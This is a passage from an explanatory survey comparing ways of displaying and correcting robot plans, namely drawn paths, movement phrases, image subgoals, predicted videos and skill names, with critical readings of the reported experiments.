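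The path has up to five points joined by straight lines. Each point has two coordinates between 0 and 255, for its position across and down the image. The first point is the gripper's current position, and the others are spread evenly over the time until the task ends. To make training examples, Lee and colleagues asked a vision-language model to point to the gripper in every frame of their recordings, then joined some of the points.

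For the mug robot, a person might see a yellow line from the gripper to the blue mug. The line is much easier to check than a list of poses, and it covers the rest of the task, whereas the numerical output covers at most the next eight actions. If the line ends at the wrong mug, the person can stop the robot before it moves.

Five points show the path only roughly, though. Recordings in the MolmoAct dataset average 112 time steps, at 15 or 20 steps a second, so each of the four line segments covers about 1.4 to 1.9 seconds of motion. The hand could swing around a bottle in that time while the drawing shows a straight line.

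The line is also flat, so it doesn't show depth. In a simple camera model, a point's distance from the centre of the picture is proportional to its sideways distance from the camera's axis divided by its depth. So a gripper 20 cm to the side and 1 m away appears at the same place as one 24 cm to the side and 1.2 m away. A line that ends on the mug in the picture could end in front of the mug or, if the view were clear, behind it. Lee and colleagues add that the predicted path can get worse when something blocks the front camera's view of the gripper.

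The drawing doesn't show the hand's orientation, its grip or its purpose either. A line to the mug could mean that the hand will grasp it, push it or knock it over. Another kind of mark could supply some of this information. Zhong and colleagues expect paths, which provide "how-to-do" guidance, to work alongside affordances, which provide "what-to-do" guidance. For instance, a mark on the mug's handle would suggest that the robot plans to grasp it.

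### Correcting a robot by drawing a line

A person can also edit the plan by drawing a new line of up to five points. The software adds the line to the camera image, and the model chooses its next action from this image and the instruction.

Lee and colleagues tested this with a clean bowl and a dirty bowl. They gave the robot an ambiguous instruction, such as "pick up the bowl", and it headed for one bowl. They then tried to redirect it to the other, either with a drawn line or with a new instruction based on wording from ten participants. They also tried the new instructions on π0-FAST, a VLA that doesn't accept drawn lines. They ran 15 trials of each method. A trial scored 0.5 if the robot moved towards the correct bowl, 0.85 if it grasped it and 1 if it lifted it.

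| Correction | Average score | Lifted the bowl | Grasped it only | Moved towards it only | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn line, MolmoAct | 75% | 7 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| New instruction, MolmoAct | 41% | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| New instruction, π0-FAST | 13% | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 |

The 75% that Lee and colleagues report as a success rate is an average of partial scores. The robot lifted the correct bowl in only 7 of 15 trials, or 47%. It at least moved towards the correct bowl in 14 trials, compared with 9 when it received new words. The line seems good at directing the robot to the correct bowl but less good at getting the robot to lift it.

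The missing depth may be part of the reason. Lee and colleagues observed that the robot often followed a drawn line correctly across the image but moved imprecisely towards or away from the camera. They don't report how many of the failed grasps this caused.

The comparison with words is also less clear than the averages make it look, because each method had 15 trials and some of the difference could be chance. Many of the new instructions used unfamiliar descriptions, such as "the bowl that is pink" or "the bowl without tissue", while the robot had trained on instructions about clean and dirty bowls. Given "lift up the dirty bowl" and "pick up the bowl that is dirty", MolmoAct lifted the correct bowl both times. The training data also gave the lines an advantage, because half of the demonstrations deliberately took alternative paths to the bowls.

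When a person draws a line, MolmoAct skips its own depth map and path and produces the action directly. The test therefore shows that the robot can follow a person's line, but not how closely it follows its own, which we would need to know to use its line as an explanation.

In a separate test, people compared paths that MolmoAct and other models had drawn on 30 images from the internet, in response to 87 written instructions. MolmoAct's paths ranked highest after more than 1,000 votes. No robot carried out the paths, so people were judging only which drawings looked right. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether people could use the paths to predict a robot's motion or catch its mistakes.

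Drawing a plan also takes time. Fang and colleagues say that earlier models with intermediate reasoning, including MolmoAct, are too slow for real-time control because they generate so much before each action. The reasoning version of MolmoAct2 predicts a depth map of 10 by 10 cells, updates only the cells where the image has changed, and then outputs the action without drawing a path. A person can inspect the map to see roughly how far away the model places the mug and the shelf, but not where the hand will go.

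## Short movement phrases and correcting a robot through them

A movement phrase is a short description of a motion, such as "move arm forward" or "close gripper". It gives less detail than a hand pose and more than a skill name. For the mug robot, the skill "pick up the mug" might break down into "move arm forward", "move arm down", "close gripper" and "move arm up". If each phrase covered about a second of motion, the 30-second job would produce about 30 phrases, compared with 2,100 pose values and four skill names. An operator could read the phrases as they appeared.

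The approach goes back to *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a VLA that chooses a phrase before each small movement. A person can replace the phrase while the robot is running. Later systems kept the idea but changed how much the words specify.

### From hand movements to phrases

To train such a robot, developers need recordings with a phrase for every moment. Belkhale and colleagues found that when people watched recordings and wrote the phrases, they used inconsistent wording, often mislabelled the transitions between movements, and misjudged the robot's direction because of the camera angle. An operator who compares a phrase with camera footage could easily make the same mistakes.

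They wrote a program to produce the labels instead:

1. It takes the nine numbers that describe the robot's action at one time step: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its orientation, two for the movement of the robot's base and one for the gripper.
2. It matches each number to a direction. For example, a change along the z axis means "up" or "down".
3. It drops every number that falls below a threshold for small movements.
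4. It joins the remaining directions, largest first, into a phrase such as "move arm forward and close gripper".

These rules can produce more than 2,500 phrases. They are the same for every task, so the developers only had to write them once.

The third step discards information that can matter later. The pose command from the previous section moves the hand 20 mm to the left, lowers it by 5 mm and turns it by 5°. With thresholds of 10 mm and 10°, for example, the phrase for this command is "move arm left". If the robot repeats the command for two seconds at ten commands a second, the phrase stays the same, although the hand drops 10 cm and turns by 100° while moving 40 cm to the left.

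### One query for the phrase, another for the action

RT-H uses the same model for both steps. The first query contains the camera image and the task, and asks which skill the robot should perform. (The prompt uses the word "skill" for what is really a movement phrase.) The model answers with a phrase. The second query contains the image, the task and the phrase, and the model answers with the change in hand pose and a gripper command. In symbols,

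π(a, z | o, g) = π_h(z | o, g) × π_l(a | o, g, z)

where o is the image, g the task, z the phrase and a the action. The first factor is the probability of the phrase, and the second is the probability of the action once the model has the phrase. The second factor still depends on the image and the task, which is why one phrase can lead to different motions.

The robot predicts the next phrase while it computes the current action, because running the queries one after the other would double the computing time.

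To correct the robot, the operator presses a key, then types a new phrase or uses a shortcut for a common one. The new phrase replaces z in the second query. If the mug robot starts to close its gripper 3 cm short of the mug, the operator can enter "move arm forward", and the model computes the hand movement from that phrase and the current image. At regular intervals, the software prompts the operator to keep the phrase, change it or hand control back to the robot.

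Belkhale and colleagues suggest displaying the robot's own phrase too, so that the operator knows what it was about to do. They measured how often the robot succeeded, but didn't test how well people could predict the motion from the display or how early people noticed mistakes.

### What the phrases did for the robot

The main test compared RT-H with RT-2, which outputs actions without phrases, on eight difficult kitchen tasks, such as opening a jar of pistachios and putting a bowl under a cereal dispenser. Both models were trained on the same 100,000 demonstrations and attempted each task ten times. RT-H succeeded in 40% of its trials and RT-2 in 25%.

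This improvement is 15 percentage points, or 60% in relative terms, though Belkhale and colleagues describe it as 15%. With 80 trials per policy, the 95% confidence intervals overlap a little, at roughly 30% to 51% for RT-H and 17% to 36% for RT-2.

Two variants help show whether the words themselves matter. In one, the team replaced each distinct phrase with an arbitrary number, and performance dropped a lot. "Move arm forward" and "move arm forward and left" share most of their words, which can help a model transfer what it learns from one to the other. Replacing them with numbers such as 12 and 85 removes that overlap.

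In the other variant, an algorithm sorted the recorded actions into 256 clusters of similar movements, and the model predicted a cluster number instead of a phrase. An operator can do very little with such a number. This variant did slightly worse than RT-H on average but better on the two hardest tasks, opening and closing the pistachio jar. The team attributes this to the clusters describing movement more finely than the phrases do. Ten trials per task are too few to be sure, but using readable phrases may reduce performance when a task needs precision.

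### Correcting with words or by remote control

RT-H succeeded nearly every time when a person corrected its phrases during the run, even on the jar tasks. The arm could evidently make most of the necessary movements, and failures usually occurred because the model had chosen the wrong phrase.

The team also trained both models on corrections, using 30 successful corrected episodes for each task. For RT-H, the corrections were phrases, and the team trained only the first query on them. For RT-2, a person took over the arm with virtual-reality equipment, and the team trained the policy on the resulting movements. RT-H's success rate rose from 40% to 63%, while RT-2's fell from 25% to 13%.

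Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the remote-control movements differed too much from those in the original training data. A phrase correction avoids this mismatch because the robot's own model still produces the movement. Belkhale and colleagues also point to the small amount of data and the single round of corrections. The fall to 13% is therefore weak evidence against remote-control corrections in general. The two policies also differed, as did the failures that people corrected, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction type.

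An operator who corrects a robot with phrases depends on the model to turn the words into a good movement. If the operator enters "move arm left" to bring the hand over a bowl and the hand overshoots, correcting it with more phrases can take longer than steering the arm directly. The team says this is rare on familiar tasks but more likely on unfamiliar ones.

RT-H got worse on one task after training on corrections. It often picked up an oatmeal packet, then kept predicting "close gripper" and never moved on. The developers could see from the text which phrase the robot was stuck on, whereas near-zero pose changes would have shown them only that the hand had stopped. They suggest "move arm up" as the next correction.

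### Same words, different motions

In RT-H, the phrase "move arm forward" has no fixed distance, speed or exact direction. When the task was to pull a napkin from a dispenser, the arm moved towards the dispenser and tilted slightly to prepare for the grasp. When the task was to put a bowl under the cereal dispenser, the same phrase made the arm move slightly down and turn its gripper, which kept it from hitting the dispenser.

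Belkhale and colleagues also measured how much the recorded actions vary under each phrase. The table gives the size of the movement in the direction each phrase names, in the robot's action units. The units for movement and rotation are not comparable.

| Phrase | Average size | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Move arm forward | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| Move arm up | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Move arm down | 8.1 | 9.0 |
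| Rotate arm right | 29.3 | 24.5 |

A "move arm forward" step one standard deviation longer than average is about nine times as long as one that is one standard deviation shorter than average (13.9 against 1.5). The hand also moves in directions the phrase doesn't mention.

Another measurement suggests how much of the action the phrase doesn't determine. On recordings of the original kitchen tasks that the models hadn't trained on, the average squared error of the predicted actions was 30.2 for RT-2 and 24.9 for RT-H. When RT-H received the correct phrase instead of predicting its own, its error fell to 17.9, still about 60% of RT-2's.

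So if the screen shows "move arm forward" as the mug robot reaches for the mug, the operator knows roughly which way the hand should go. The fingers might end up around the mug, or they might push it into the glass behind it. The phrase is the same in both cases. (Whether the arm really follows the phrase is a separate matter, which takes other experiments to settle.)

### Adding distances to the words

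One remedy is to put the missing quantities into the text. In *Language-Grounded Decoupled Action Representation for Robotic Manipulation*, Weng, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise RT-H and similar systems for phrases that leave out how far the hand moves or turns. Their own training descriptions include these quantities, as in an instruction to move half a metre forward, turn 90° about the z axis and close the gripper. However, the model uses these descriptions only during training and outputs actions without them when the robot runs, so an operator has nothing extra to read.

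In *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes every level of the plan as text. It first lists the subtasks, then gives a direction for each one, such as "move down and slightly forward", and finally writes the hand movements in ordinary digits. This format was meant to help train a vision-language model to control a robot without losing its general knowledge, but people can read the output too. The numbers cover only changes in position, not rotations, and are about as hard to read as pose commands.

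A developer can also set the distance of each movement in advance. *Show-Harness* (Chen, Bai et al., 2026) connects a general vision-language model to a robot through a short list of commands, including MV_LEFT, MV_UP and GRASP. Each movement command normally moves the hand 2 cm, or 4 cm when the target is still out of the wrist camera's view. Software converts the commands into motion by a fixed rule, so the meaning of MV_LEFT doesn't depend on the scene, unlike "move arm left" in RT-H. People can control the robot with the same commands from a keyboard.

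MV_DOWN commands a fixed step, but it may hardly move the hand if the hand is already touching the table. The software therefore compares the distance the hand moved with the commanded distance and sends the model a contact warning if the hand fell short.

### Do the names matter if there is a key?

Chen and colleagues tested how much the command names contribute. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to put a block or a banana on a plate using the six movement commands. They ran 20 trials with each of four versions of the commands.

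| Commands | Written description of their effects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful names | Yes | The standard version |
| Meaningful names | No | Usable but less efficient |
| Arbitrary symbols | Yes | Nearly as good as the standard version |
| Arbitrary symbols | No | 1 success in 20 trials |

In the last version, the model had to try each symbol and work out its effect from images taken before and after the movement. It got 23.3% of the meanings right, while assigning the six meanings to the six symbols at random would get about 17% right on average.

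Gemini therefore hardly needed the names when it had a written key. Replacing phrases with numbers did a lot of harm in RT-H, but that model had to learn thousands of possible labels from examples, with no key to explain how they were related. Gemini had six symbols and a description of each.

The names alone were not always clear. Under the model's instructions, a target near the bottom of the main camera image calls for MV_FWD and one near the top calls for MV_BACK. Many people who saw only the image and the names would probably guess the opposite.

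It would be reasonable to try a similar key on an operator's screen, with each command's direction and distance. No people took part in the experiment, so we can't tell from it how much the key would help them. A person might learn six symbols after watching the arm for a minute, or might forget the key under pressure and rely on the names. The task was also different, because the model chose commands, while an operator checking a plan has to predict what someone else's commands will do.

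### Instructions about how to do a task

People can also give more detail at the start instead of correcting the robot along the way. In *FineVLA*, Hu, Huang and colleagues trained policies on instructions that specify details such as which arm to use, where to grasp an object and which way to turn it. The detailed instructions average 96.8 words, compared with 9.3 for the original ones, such as "pick up the cup". Because these are instructions to the robot, the work tests whether words can control the details of a movement, not whether a person can understand the robot's plan.

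On a real two-armed robot, the best policy trained on an equal mix of short and detailed instructions. It scored 62.7 out of 100, compared with 49.9 for a policy trained only on short instructions and 54.4 for one trained only on detailed ones. The scores include partial credit for completed steps, so they are not success rates. The share of trials in which the robot violated the instruction fell from 34% with short instructions to 12% with the mixture.

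| Detail in the instruction | Score, short instructions only | Score, equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object | 22 | 40 |
| Standing or lying object | 24 | 47 |
| Direction of approach | 60 | 78 |
| Direction of rotation | 76 | 86 |
| Which arm to use | 60 | 64 |
| Left arm with right-hand bowl, a new combination | 0 | 10 |

The robot often failed even after an explicit instruction. Sometimes it chose the wrong object or arm, and sometimes it grasped the object poorly or didn't complete a turn. Hu and colleagues found that the new combination was especially hard because the policy didn't connect the chosen arm with the unfamiliar target.

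An operator can also use only a limited amount of text. At 240 words a minute, an average detailed instruction takes about 24 seconds to read, which is most of the time the mug robot needs for the entire job.

### What a single sentence can repair

RT-H learned to follow movement phrases, but many VLAs did not, and retraining them for every new kitchen is expensive. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) asked which failures a person could correct without changing the policy. They tested two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 74 distinct instructions in simulation and sorted the instructions that led to failures into four groups.

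| What went wrong | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the task | 47% | 50% | Takes the bowl in the middle of the image instead of the middle of the row |
| Failed to recognise the object | 25% | 22% | Takes a can instead of the milk |
| Misjudged distance or force | 23% | 22% | Reaches for the right object but stops short |
| Lost track of the steps | 5% | 7% | Completes the first step and abandons the second |

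The method can correct only errors of distance or force. A person watches a video of the failure and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts this into an axis, a direction, a rough size and a time window. On the next attempt, the software adds a small downward movement to the policy's actions during that window, then lets the policy finish without further changes.

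In simulation, the corrections rescued 65 of 139 failed attempts at familiar tasks and 33 of 328 at unfamiliar ones. Kwon and colleagues didn't compare this with trying again without corrections, so some of the recoveries may be luck.

The results on a real arm are clearer. After the team moved the robot's base, it often missed its grasp. Corrections that took 40 to 80 seconds to write raised its success from 10 of 30 trials to all 30 in each of two conditions with familiar objects, and from 2 of 30 to 24 with a new object. Success at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 out of 30, because the robot never got past the first step and moving the hand a little further could not help.

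A stored correction can also cause failures when the robot doesn't need it. In a simulated task of putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door, the policy succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts without help. When the team applied the same correction to all 50, it fixed 5 of the 9 failures but made 8 of the 41 successes fail, for a net loss of three.

A phrase like "move arm down" leaves out the distance and timing, which the person supplied here. Corrections in the same format from GPT-5 mini, a vision-language model shown the same failures, rescued none of the simulated ones in up to ten attempts. People may judge distance and timing better, but the team tested only one small model with a simple prompt. They also wrote all the human corrections themselves. An operator who doesn't know how the software interprets "slightly" and "more" might need several tries to get the mug onto the shelf.

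## Image subgoals and predicted videos: seeing the intended result

A picture of the gripper closed around the white mug shows where the hand should stop, which the phrase "move arm down" leaves out. It also shows which mug the robot is going to take. Some robots generate image subgoals like this one as they work.

*Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (Black, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2023) describes SuSIE, an early system of this kind. SuSIE consists of an image editor and a goal-reaching policy, trained separately.

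### From a command to a picture to a movement

The image editor started as InstructPix2Pix, a model that changes a photograph according to a written instruction. Black and colleagues trained it further on about 45,000 captioned robot recordings and 75,000 short clips of people handling objects. Each training example paired a frame with a later one from the same recording, which was 11 to 14 time steps ahead in the robot recordings.

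The goal-reaching policy receives the current camera image and the edited picture, but no words. In symbols, the editor is p(s′ | s, l) and the policy is π(a | s, s′), where s is the current image, l the command, s′ the picture and a the action. A run goes like this:

1. The editor takes the camera image and the command and outputs a picture of 256 by 256 pixels.
2. The policy acts for 20 steps, trying to reach the state in the picture.
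3. The editor takes a new camera image and draws the next picture.

At ten steps a second, the mug robot would get a new picture every two seconds, showing the scene a little over one second ahead. The 15 pictures for the job arrive one at a time as the robot works, so an operator can't approve them all in advance. The first might show the gripper near the fridge handle, while the picture of the mug on the shelf appears only when the arm has almost put the mug there. The operator has about two seconds to check each picture while the arm is moving.

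Black and colleagues tested SuSIE on nine tasks in three scenes. The table shows average success rates.

| Method | Familiar scene | Scene with a bell pepper | Unfamiliar table and objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuSIE | 87% | 50% | 88% |
| Goal-reaching policy with a real photograph of the finished task | 83% | 5% | 78% |
| RT-2-X, a VLA with 55 billion parameters | 43% | 0% | 75% |
| Similar policy with words instead of pictures | 63% | 20% | 18% |

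The robot almost never grasped the pepper when given the photograph of the finished task as its goal, even though the photograph contained no generation errors. The pepper was light, smooth and nearly as wide as the gripper. SuSIE's intermediate pictures showed how to position the gripper around it, while the photograph showed only the pepper in its container.

In a simulated test with chains of five instructions, SuSIE completed the first instruction in 87% of runs and all five in 26%. The other methods in the comparison completed the first instruction in at most 69% of runs and all five in at most 6%.

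### What a person can check in a picture

In an image subgoal, a person can see at a glance whether the robot is going to take the white mug or the blue one, and whether the mug will stand upright on the shelf or hang over its edge. They can also see any other change the image editor has drawn, such as a milk carton that has tipped over.

However, the picture doesn't show the order of events. If the mug is visible on the fridge shelf, the door must be open, but a person can't tell whether the robot will open it before picking up the mug, as a one-armed robot must. A picture of the completed job is even less useful because it shows only a closed fridge and an empty space on the counter. The mug could be standing on the shelf, lying on its side or somewhere outside the camera's view.

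The image also doesn't show the path the arm will take. The policy has 20 steps to reach the pictured state, and on the way the arm could pass over the milk carton or hit it. Small distances are hard to judge. If the camera view is a metre wide, each of the 256 pixels across covers about 4 mm, so a 1 cm gap between the mug and the closing door is only two or three pixels wide.

Weight and friction don't show in a picture. In *VPTwin*, Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model estimate the properties of a cup from camera images. It suggested a mass between 30 and 70 g and a coefficient of friction between 0.4 and 1.4. To lift a cup of mass m with friction coefficient μ, each of two fingers has to press with at least mg/2μ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. That minimum is 0.1 N for the lightest cup with the most friction and 0.9 N for the heaviest with the least,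 but the picture of the lifted cup would look the same in both cases.

Finally, a picture can be too specific. Kang and Kuo (2024) point out in *Incorporating Task Progress Knowledge for Subgoal Generation in Robotic Manipulation* that it represents only one arrangement of the scene. If it shows the mug at the left end of the shelf, a viewer can't tell whether the left end matters or any free spot would do.

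### Pictures that don't fit together

Each picture may look reasonable even when the sequence does not. Kang and Kuo give the example of a robot told to pick up a cup when there are several on the table. One picture might send the gripper towards one cup and the next towards another. An operator who saw only the second picture would have no reason to object.

Pictures at fixed intervals can also miss an important moment. In one recording of a drawer being opened, two pictures taken 16 steps apart showed the gripper approaching the handle and then already inside it. Neither showed the gripper aligning above the handle, which is the hard part.

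Kang and Kuo's own system, TaKSIE, learns from frames at key moments instead. It generates the next picture when the robot has nearly reached the state shown in the current one or has spent too long trying. It keeps a record of progress so that successive pictures follow the same approach. This consistency would probably make the sequence easier for a person to follow, though the aim was to improve the robot's performance.

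### Whether the robot can get there

SuSIE's image editor has no information about what the policy can do. Black and colleagues explain that the editor treats any state reachable in the training recordings as one the policy can also reach. They often found that the policy, not the image, limited performance.

In *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2024) ran SuSIE on five robot arms, which practised tasks and collected their own data. The team then retrained the goal-reaching policy on the successful attempts and left the image editor unchanged. Average success across ten scenes rose from 28% to 57%.

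The same editor therefore supplied pictures to a robot that failed about 70% of the time and later to one that failed about 40% of the time. A viewer couldn't have told from the pictures which robot they were watching.

Zhou and colleagues also note that the same scene and command can produce different pictures, because the editor builds each one from random noise. They found this variation useful for exploration, but it means an operator who approves one picture can't assume the robot will aim for the same result the next time it gets that command in the same scene.

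### Predicted videos

A video can show what happens between two pictures. In *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to turn a photograph and an instruction into a three-second video of the task, at 16 frames a second. For the mug robot, it might show a human hand gripping the fridge handle and pulling the door open.

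Other software converts the video into robot motion. It reconstructs the hand in three dimensions, maps the finger positions onto a robot hand, and uses inverse kinematics for the arm. The robot then carries out the motion open-loop, without using new camera images to correct itself.

Generating one video takes several minutes on a single high-end processor, which is far too slow for real-time control but gives a person time to watch the whole plan before anything moves. The model can also extend a video to cover several stages, so someone could in principle check that the door opens before the hand picks up the mug. But the plan would be out of date if anyone moved the mug in the meantime.

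The motion in the video can also differ from the robot's. The team adjusted the training clips to human speed, so the video doesn't reliably show how fast the robot will move. On an arm with a two-fingered gripper, a separate program proposes the grasp, because a human grasp doesn't translate directly to two fingers. In some trials with a humanoid, the team put tape on the gripper to make up for limited torque or friction, which a video of a human hand would not have revealed.

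### How often the videos are right

To test the videos, Chen and colleagues asked outside participants to photograph everyday scenes and propose short tasks, such as flushing a toilet or tearing tape. They kept 100 tasks and had each of four models generate four videos per task. Outside annotators then scored the videos.

| What the annotators checked | Large Video Planner | Wan 2.1 | Hunyuan | Cosmos-Predict 2 |
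|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand touches the right object in the right place | 87.3% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 45.3% |
| Last frame shows the requested result | 63.2% | 47.0% | 27.3% | 11.9% |
| Right contact, right result and plausible motion | 59.3% | 39.3% | 13.5% | 7.5% |
| All of these, with no visible physical errors | 44.0% | 20.5% | 7.2% | 2.5% |

Even the best model produced a flawless video less than half the time. The second and third rows also show that a correct last frame can be misleading. About half of Hunyuan's videos with the right last frame had the wrong contact or implausible motion earlier, compared with only about 6% of Large Video Planner's.

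On real robots, the humanoid with a five-fingered hand succeeded in 34 of 60 trials, including 6 of 10 attempts to open a door. The arm with a gripper succeeded in 14 of 40 trials on the standard tasks. The failures include both bad videos and good videos that the robot carried out badly, so these counts don't show how well a video predicts success.

### Errors that are easy or hard to see

Some errors in generated images and videos are obvious. Xiao and colleagues list objects that pass through each other, float, or move without anything touching them. Black and colleagues saw invented background objects, especially when they trained the image editor only on robot recordings and then used it in unfamiliar scenes.

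The invented objects did less harm than one might expect. In the two unfamiliar scenes, the robot succeeded 30% and 80% of the time with the robot-only editor, compared with 50% and 88% with the full version. Black and colleagues suggest that the policy attends mainly to the gripper's pose and the target object. If so, a gripper drawn 1 cm too high could make the robot miss, while an invented jar behind the mug may have no effect, even though most viewers would notice the jar first.

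Video adds the problem of keeping frames consistent. Black and colleagues also tested UniPi, an earlier method that generates a video and works out an action from each pair of neighbouring frames. Its frames often didn't fit together, and its average success rate was between 0% and 5% in the three scenes. Black and colleagues built their own version of UniPi because the original models weren't public, so the result may understate the original's performance.

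Overly optimistic predictions are harder to catch than physically impossible ones. An operator would notice a mug floating above the shelf, but has no reason to question one standing where it should. Robot recordings contain mostly successful attempts, so a model that learns from them may predict success even for an action that will fail. When Xiao and colleagues trained their own system only on successes, it failed to show a drawer staying partly open or a cup slipping after a flawed movement.

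Adding 118 simulated failures to the training data made the predicted videos of failed drawer attempts more similar to what happened in the simulator, by about 1 decibel on a standard measure of image similarity. For cups, the gain was less than 0.1 decibels.

### VPTwin: checking a plan twice

SuSIE and Large Video Planner generate the picture first, and the robot then looks for actions that match it. VPTwin starts with the actions and predicts their result, so its video is a forecast instead of a goal.

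It needs a simulated copy of the scene, which a vision-language model builds from camera images. The model also divides the task into six stages, each with its own test of success. For each stage, the system goes through these steps:

1. The vision-language model proposes an action, and inverse kinematics turns it into joint movements.
2. A physics simulator runs the movements ten times, changing details such as the object's position, mass and friction between runs.
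3. A video model predicts what the real camera would see, using the current image, the movements and the ten simulations.
4. The vision-language model examines still frames from the main simulation and from the predicted video. The action passes only if both meet the test.
5. If either fails, the model revises the action, up to three times.

The robot moves only after all six stages have passed, and it then carries out the entire plan.

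Xiao and colleagues compared VPTwin with SIMPACT, a planner that checks its plans only in simulation, and with the VLA π0.5, which has no such check. They also ran the rejected plans on the robot to find out whether the rejections were correct.

| Method | Cup: successes | Cup: accepted plans that failed | Drawer: successes | Drawer: accepted plans that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPTwin | 3 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
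| SIMPACT | 2 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| π0.5 | 0 of 7 | no check | 0 of 5 | no check |

All eight plans that VPTwin accepted succeeded, and all four that it rejected failed. For someone deciding whether to let a robot move, this is more useful than the success rate, which for cups was only one trial better than SIMPACT's.

Eight plans is a very small sample, however. If three in ten accepted plans were bad, a run of eight good ones would still happen about 6% of the time. VPTwin also had recordings of people doing the task by remote control and checked its plan stage by stage, while SIMPACT had no such recordings and judged whole plans. These differences may explain as much of the improvement as the predicted video does.

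### Are the pictures transparent to people?

*From Video to Control* (Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that learn robot control from videos without action labels. Some keep the link between video and action inside a single network, and some pass it through latent actions, which people can't read. Others produce an explicit target, such as a subgoal image or a video plan, for a controller to follow. Zheng and colleagues say that explicit targets improve transparency, but they warn that errors in later stages can largely determine how well the robot performs, and that a given robot may be unable to carry out a visually accurate prediction.

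The claim is correct in the sense that people can look at an image or video before the robot moves, whether or not the robot uses it to choose its motion. That doesn't mean they will judge the plan correctly.

Of the experiments above, only Chen and colleagues' asked people to judge generated plans. The annotators scored videos on the four criteria, but they weren't asked to predict what a robot would do, and no robot carried out the videos. The other teams measured robot success or image quality, so only the researchers' own inspection of the pictures supports the claim that a person can check these systems' plans by looking at them. The next section covers a study with 93 participants, but its videos showed simulated plans, which don't have an image generator's errors.

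VPTwin's procedure would suit such a test if people replaced the vision-language model. They would watch each predicted video and accept or reject the plan, and the robot would then carry out every plan in a safe setting, including the rejected ones. Optimistic videos would be especially useful to include, such as one that shows a drawer closing when the real drawer does not close.

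## Skill names: what they tell a person and what they hide

A list of skill names such as "open the fridge, pick up the mug, place the mug on the shelf, close the fridge" describes the whole job in order before the arm moves. A picture of the mug on the shelf doesn't show that order. But a reader of the list might not notice if two steps were in the wrong order, because the names don't include the conditions that make an order right or wrong.

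### What a skill contains besides its name

Robot engineers often store those conditions with the skill. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Integration and Improvement of Robotic Assembly using Skill Graph Representations*, define a skill as six items:

S = (v, N, π, P_pre, P_post, E)

Their two industrial arms build LEGO structures, but the definition fits a kitchen just as well.

| Symbol | Item | For "pick up the mug" |
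|---|---|---|
| v | Verb | Pick up |
| N | Nouns: the objects, robot and surroundings | The mug, the arm, the kitchen |
| π | Controller that produces the motion | A trained policy or a programmed routine |
| P_pre | Preconditions | The hand is empty and the mug is within reach |
| P_post | Postconditions | The mug is in the hand |
| E | Evaluator, which rates how well the skill suits the situation | The likely success rate or the time needed |

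An operator's screen usually shows a skill's verb and one or two nouns. Someone who also knows the postcondition, the result the developer wrote down in advance, can predict the outcome without following the movement. If "open the fridge" succeeds, the door will be open, whether the hand pulled the handle from above or from the side. Someone reading joint torques would have to work out the result from masses, speeds and contacts.

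The prediction depends on each skill succeeding. If each of the four skills works 90% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole job works about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A robot whose skills each work 99% of the time would complete the job about 96% of the time, but its plan would list the same four names.

One name can also cover different motions. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a gripper usually grasps an object from the side, while a suction cup usually attaches from above. They call both actions "pick" because the object ends up attached to the arm either way. The evaluator favours suction for objects wider than the gripper. A suction cup coming down on an open mug would probably not lift it, but a reader could not tell that from the word "pick".

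Skills can contain other skills. In the LEGO system, the "assemble" skill expands into "detect", "pick", "transit" and "place", but the planner can treat it as a single skill with its own preconditions and postconditions. A developer could bundle the mug robot's four steps in the same way. If the screen then showed only "put the mug in the fridge", the operator would again be unable to see the order of the steps.

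### Checking the mug plan line by line

Yu and colleagues' planner lets one skill follow another only if the first skill's postconditions ensure the next skill's preconditions. A person can apply the same test on paper. At the start, the robot's hand is empty, the door is closed and the mug is on the counter within reach.

| Step | Must be true before | Should be true after |
|---|---|---|
| Open the fridge | Hand empty, door closed | Door open |
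| Pick up the mug | Hand empty, mug within reach | Mug in hand |
| Place the mug on the shelf | Mug in hand, door open | Mug on shelf, hand empty |
| Close the fridge | Hand empty, door open | Door closed |

The first line passes because the hand is empty and the door is closed. Opening the door leaves the hand empty again, so the robot can pick up the mug. It is then holding the mug in front of an open door, as the third line requires. Placing the mug frees the hand to close the door.

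If we swap the first two lines, the robot can pick up the mug, but the plan fails at its second line because "open the fridge" needs an empty hand. Restoring the order would fix the plan, as would adding a step to put the mug down before opening the door. A robot with two arms might not need either fix, since its other hand could open the door.

The four steps can go in 24 different orders. With one arm and the conditions in the table, only one of them works.

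This check assumes that anything a step doesn't mention stays as it was. The table lists no effect on the door for "pick up the mug", so the door counts as open when the robot comes back with the mug, though a real fridge door may swing shut by itself in the meantime. The table also leaves out whether the shelf has room for the mug and whether anyone is standing in the way of the door, so a plan can pass every line of the check and still fail.

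### Why people tend to think in such names

People divide ordinary activity into units that resemble skill names. In *Perceiving, remembering, and communicating structure in events*, Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues asked participants to watch videos of everyday events and mark where one unit ended and the next began, once for large units and once for small ones. Some participants also described each unit. The marks and descriptions suggested that people spontaneously understood the events as wholes made of parts; for example, making a bed includes putting on the sheet. This structure was stronger when people described the activity while they watched.

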